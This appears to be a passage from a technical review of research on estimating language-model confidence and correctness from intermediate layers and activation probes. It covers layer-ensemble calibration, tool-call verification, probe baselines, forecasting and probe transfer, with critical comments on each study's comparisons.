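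They compared three ways of using validation data to choose layers. "Best layer" uses the layer with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over languages. "Good layers" averages the probabilities from all layers whose average ECE is lower than the last layer's. LACE (language-aware confidence ensemble) does the same, but chooses the layers separately for each language using that language's ECE. The table shows invented ECEs for a 32-layer model.

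| Layer | English | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 28 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The first method uses layer 28 for both languages, and the second averages layers 28 and 30. For Swahili, LACE averages layers 26, 28 and 30. For English, no earlier layer is better than the last, so the last layer is the natural choice.

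The next table gives the real results on MMMLU for LLaMA3 and for Aya, a model designed for many languages. Isotonic regression is a more flexible correction than temperature scaling. It maps each confidence to a new value using a step function that never decreases.

| Confidence | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
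| Last layer, temperature scaling | 23.4% | 0.64 | 15.4% | 0.68 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 20.2% | 0.63 | 9.2% | 0.68 |
| Best layer | 14.3% | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |
| Good layers | 11.8% | 0.74 | 13.1% | 0.69 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
| LACE, temperature scaling | 4.3% | 0.73 | 4.9% | 0.68 |

### Better ranking or only a different level?

For LLaMA3, the earlier layers also rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably, which temperature scaling could not do. In the 70-billion-parameter version, LACE raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79. For Aya, the ranking stayed about the same on MMMLU and got worse on Belebele, a reading test, where the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.70. LACE therefore improved only the overall level of Aya's confidence, and isotonic regression on the last layer alone lowered the ECE further than uncorrected LACE did.

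An overconfident model will often have a better-calibrated layer before its last one, even if that layer contains no extra information. Aya's average confidence on MMMLU was 77%, but only 49% of its answers were right. Early layers typically give the eventual answer a probability near zero. If that probability rises gradually to 77%, it must pass through 49%, and the ECE can be low there just because average confidence matches accuracy. This can't fully explain LLaMA3's results, since its average confidence was 36% and its accuracy 43%, and it wouldn't explain better ranking in either model.

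Comparing the corrected last layer with corrected LACE isn't entirely fair. The last-layer baselines use one correction for all languages, while LACE is given the language of each example and fits a separate correction for each language. The obvious baseline would be a last layer with a separate temperature for each language, but the paper doesn't include it. The good-layers method, like the last-layer baselines, uses one correction for all languages. With a single temperature, it had a Brier score of 0.200 for LLaMA3, compared with 0.226 for the last layer. For Aya with isotonic regression, the scores were 0.218 and 0.220.

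I also doubt that LLaMA3 was originally as miscalibrated as its ECE suggests. In Arabic, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 33%, an accuracy of 38% and a Brier score of 0.244. By Murphy's decomposition, these figures imply a resolution of at least 0.10. That seems too high, because the resolution is only about 0.06 in English, where confidence separates right from wrong answers far better (an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.61 in Arabic). Perhaps the ECE and the Brier score use confidences computed in different ways.

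The method also works less well when the model writes out its answers. LACE lowered LLaMA3's average ECE from 35% to 19% on mathematics problems in several languages, and from 24% to 21% on open questions. In English, it made calibration worse on both by about three percentage points. On the mathematics problems, a selector that used the layers' confidences to choose a layer for each problem, without using the language as an input, did as well as LACE.

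### Provisional tool calls

A tool call is a command that a language model writes for another program, such as a request for a five-day weather forecast for Sydney. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) judges whether such a call is correct by applying the output head at every layer and training a classifier on the results, so it combines both approaches.

1. Let the model write the tool call as usual.
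2. Apply the output head to every layer at each position and take the most likely token. This gives one provisional string per layer.
3. Measure how similar each string is to the final call, using the activations of a separate language model.
4. Train a classifier on these similarities and the call's overall probability to predict whether the call is correct.

For the Sydney request, layers 5 and 15 of Llama3-8B gave gibberish, layer 25 gave words such as "weather" and "Sydney", and layer 31 gave most of the final call. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues expected a call to be more trustworthy if it forms gradually over the second half of the network than if it changes drastically in the last few layers, even if the final probabilities are the same. Prediction depth is based on much the same idea.

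They scored the method by the decisions it leads to. A correct call earns 1 when executed, a wrong one costs r, and doing nothing earns 0. With confidence p, executing the call is worth p − r(1 − p) on average, so it pays only if

$$p > \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

A call that could wrongly delete a user's files might have r = 9, which requires a confidence above 0.9, while one that could look up the wrong tennis player might have r = 1/9, which requires a confidence above only 0.1. The table gives the utility averaged over all thresholds. Its MICE results are for the version that uses a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The recalibrated column shows the better of two methods that correct the call's probability.

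| Model | Call's probability | Recalibrated | MICE | MICE on unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −0.127 | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.458 | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

The raw probability does no better than never executing anything, which earns 0. MICE was no better calibrated overall than the recalibrated probability, so its advantage came from telling correct calls from incorrect ones. On tools absent from the classifier's training data, MICE did worse than the recalibrated probability for two of the three models, which weakens the paper's claim that it generalizes to new tools.

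The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the intermediate layers, because MICE uses one similarity per layer while the baselines use a single number. A classifier trained on the final probability of every token in the call might have reduced the difference.

### ACUTE and its utility score

*The ACUTE Protocol*, by Subramani and colleagues, uses activations directly instead of provisional strings. The basic method averages one layer's activations over the answer's tokens and trains a random forest on that average and the answer's probability. Two variants use all layers. One computes the cosine similarity between each layer's average activation and the last layer's, which gives one number per layer. The other uses principal component analysis to compress each layer's activations to 10 or 20 numbers, keeping the directions in which they vary most.

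If the user trusts only answers with a confidence above τ, the utility score EURO is

$$\text{EURO}(\tau) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, the threshold is 0.9, and an estimator accepts 30 answers, of which 29 are right. It rejects 39 of the 40 wrong answers, so its EURO is (0.1 × 29 + 0.9 × 39)/(0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40) = 0.90. Rejecting everything would score 0.86, because at a high threshold most of the credit comes from rejecting wrong answers. The overall score averages EURO over all thresholds. If 70% of the answers are right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.77 on this average, so small differences above 0.77 matter more than they seem to.

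The table gives the overall score, averaged over six models, on MMLU (English exam questions in 57 subjects), tool calls and short summaries of scientific papers. Among single layers, it shows the best in each third of the network.

| Estimator | MMLU | Tool calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's probability | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best output-only method | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Early layer | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
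| Middle layer | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Late layer | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| All layers, cosine similarities | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| All layers, 20 components each | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Using activations clearly improves on the output for MMLU and tool calls, but hardly at all for summaries. Little, if any, of this improvement comes from combining layers. On MMLU, a single late layer does better than either combination. On tool calls, the 20-component version scores only 0.01 higher than the best single layer, and the cosine version scores 0.04 lower.

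Activations from the first third of the network score 0.86 on tool calls, far above the output-only methods. This is surprising, because early layers mostly reflect the words themselves. Perhaps the random forest just learned which tools the model tends to misuse. The output-only methods couldn't learn this, because they use the call's probability and not its text.

### A stronger output baseline

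*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses a stronger output-side baseline. It combines five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, the answer's length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. The paper then adds to this baseline the score of a probe on one layer, 70% of the way through the network, and measures how much the AUROC rises.

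One task asked for the official identifiers of software weaknesses and hacking techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Output only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
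| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The probe adds almost nothing to what the output already contains, despite its AUROC of 0.944. However, the identifier task leaves little room for improvement. The same identifiers can appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could partly memorize which ones are fake. For Qwen, the identifier alone gives an AUROC of 0.983.

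In the multiple-choice result, which is more informative, the activations add 0.03 to 0.06. Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full text of its response to the baseline, the gain from Llama's activations shrank from 0.060 to 0.039. So about a third of the apparent gain was available from the text. The remaining gain doesn't prove that an intermediate layer is needed, because they didn't test a probe on the last layer.

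Activations have a larger advantage when the model is confidently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the activations of four models had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while three measures based on the output had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64. One was the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. On three more ordinary question sets, this measure had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about the same as the probes' 0.91 to 0.97.

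However, Cho and colleagues gave the models right and wrong answers from the datasets instead of having them generate their own. Errors may be easier to detect in supplied text than in a model's own answers, so these AUROCs may not apply to a model in use.

### Which layer, and how many?

The best layer for a probe is usually between the middle and the end. Cho and colleagues found it at 46% to 75% of the depth in the eight larger models they tested, but at the last layer in three versions of GPT-2. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that the best layer varies with the dataset as well as the model.

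An intermediate layer may be better calibrated than the last one while ranking answers about equally well. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which covers questions about financial reports, the AUROC rose until about two thirds of the way through the network and then stayed level through the last layer. ACUTE's curves on MMLU were also flat over roughly the last third. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes worked best around layers 16 to 24, and their calibration often got worse in the final layers.

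Evidence on combining layers is mixed. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) averaged the predictions of probes on several layers and beat the best single layer in all nine tests, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086 in AUROC. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained one probe on the joined activations of the best three to five layers and found no meaningful gain. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) found larger gains, of 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points over the best single layer.

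The gains of under 0.01 are about what we would expect from averaging away a little noise. Larger gains would be more interesting, but they could also come from the extra parameters that a probe usually has when it reads several layers. A second model's activations would be a useful control, as they are for image classifiers.

### Forecasting real events

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether forecasts of real events would be correct. One question was which court would hold a rapper's first hearing. Their main model, the 36-layer Eternis-Forecaster 8B, receives news articles, reasons about them, and writes an answer with a probability.

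The probes have to summarize the activations of thousands of tokens. With h_t for the activation at token t of N, Sarfati and colleagues tried three summaries:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t h_t, \qquad \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (L^\top h_t)(R^\top h_t)^\top$$

The first is a plain average, and the second is a weighted average with weights a_t that the probe learns. The third projects each activation onto a few learned directions, the columns of L and R, and records how the projections vary together.

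All three kinds of probe ranked forecasts best in layers 19 to 24. But the weighted-average probes were persistently overconfident, while the third kind ranked forecasts about equally well and was much better calibrated.

The table compares the chosen probe, which reads layer 21, with the probability the model writes in its output. It covers ten attempts at each of 302 questions.

| Confidence | AUROC | ECE |
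|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 21 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Written probability | 0.758 | 0.093 |

The probe's advantage is entirely in calibration. Forecasts with a written probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Since the probe and the written probability rank forecasts equally well, a simple correction of the written probability, fitted on the labels used to train the probe, would probably have removed most of the advantage, but the study doesn't test one here. Sarfati and colleagues also seem to have chosen this probe from 756 combinations of layer, position and type using its results on the test questions, so its scores may be slightly too good. The advantage carried over to sports news (an ECE of 0.064 compared with 0.089) and to questions from Al Jazeera (0.140 compared with 0.178).

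Probes at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Like the difficulty probes, they must rely on features of the question and its articles, such as whether the articles contain the answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. But if about a tenth of the prompts contained the answer, a probe that detected only this would have an AUROC of just 0.61 or so.

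A probe improved more on the written probabilities of two general-purpose models, which the researchers had not trained for forecasting. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.78 and lowered the ECE from 0.255 to 0.102. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it lowered the ECE from 0.287 to 0.054. The ranking also improved for GLM-4.7-Flash, but that gain was no longer clearly above zero once the researchers removed attempts in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

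### Written confidence and the internal signal

Many studies find that a model's activations predict correctness better than the confidence it writes. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, layer probes beat written confidence in all three domains tested. The margin was 0.09 to 0.15 AUROC on factual recall and logical reasoning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier results in which probes reached 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where written confidence was close to chance.

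Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of this gap in the model's activations. They trained one probe to predict how often the model answers a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it writes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variance on test questions and the second explained 85%. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents accuracy and written confidence separately.

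Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence for this than they appear. If two entries of an activation are always equal, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second have perpendicular weights but make identical predictions. This model's activations also have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The correlation between the two probes' predictions would be a better test.

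Miao and Ungar's steering experiments are more convincing. They took the average difference between a model's activations when it wrote high versus low confidence for the same question. Adding or subtracting this difference moved Llama-3.1-8B's written confidence on MATH problems from 45% up to 86% or down to 18%. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. The model's activations thus contained a usable estimate of its accuracy that its written confidence did not reflect.

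A model's confidence rating seems to be a worse guide to correctness when the model also solves the problem in the same response. When Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence, the direction from low to high confidence had a cosine of up to 0.26 with the direction from low to high accuracy. When it did both, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Asking for the rating separately may therefore be more reliable.

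A model's output can contain information about correctness even when its written confidence does not. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The confidence numbers these models wrote gave no useful signal. The probabilities they assigned to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", gave some signal, and agreement among twenty sampled answers was better calibrated still. Outperforming a written confidence number is therefore only weak evidence that a probe is better than the output as a whole.

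Activations can still improve a prediction that already combines several output signals. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) predicted whether a model's second answer would be right from the model's written confidence, its verdict on its first answer, the answer's probability and its consistency over 20 samples. Adding a probe on the activations raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934.

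### Transfer to new tasks

A probe trained on one set of questions often fails on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question sets. They then trained probes on several datasets at once, always leaving out the one they tested on.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Other sets, trained on TruthfulQA | Other sets, trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
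| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The signal can still be present when a probe fails. On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, but probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. A score well below 0.5 means that the probe is informative but its predictions are reversed. Training a probe on several datasets forces it to find a direction that works for all of them, which helped every larger model but did little for GPT-2.

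The choice of layer can affect whether a probe transfers, even when it makes little difference on the original task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and got almost perfect results from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions of those statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes at the middle layers didn't have this problem. Difficulty probes tested on a new language also did best in the middle layers.

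Choosing a better layer doesn't always fix a failing probe, though. *DECK* (2026) trained probes on trivia questions at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 of Llama-3-8B. They did about equally well on new trivia questions, scoring 0.70 to 0.74. On SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions, the probes at layers 16 and 32 failed, and those at layers 8 and 24 were only slightly better than chance.

Probes transfer best between similar tasks, as earlier work cited in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also found. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on school word problems worked nearly as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on MATH and tested them on problems from harder competitions. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write calibrated confidences, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the best measure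 based on the output. The probe's ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.125 for written confidence corrected by isotonic regression.

But a probe can transfer poorly even between tasks that share a subject. *Confidently Wrong* used two benchmarks of questions about financial reports. Moving a probe from one to the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe then usually did worse than signals from the model's output, which needed no training. Anyone who moves a probe to a new task should therefore first label some answers from that task and check that the probe still beats those signals.
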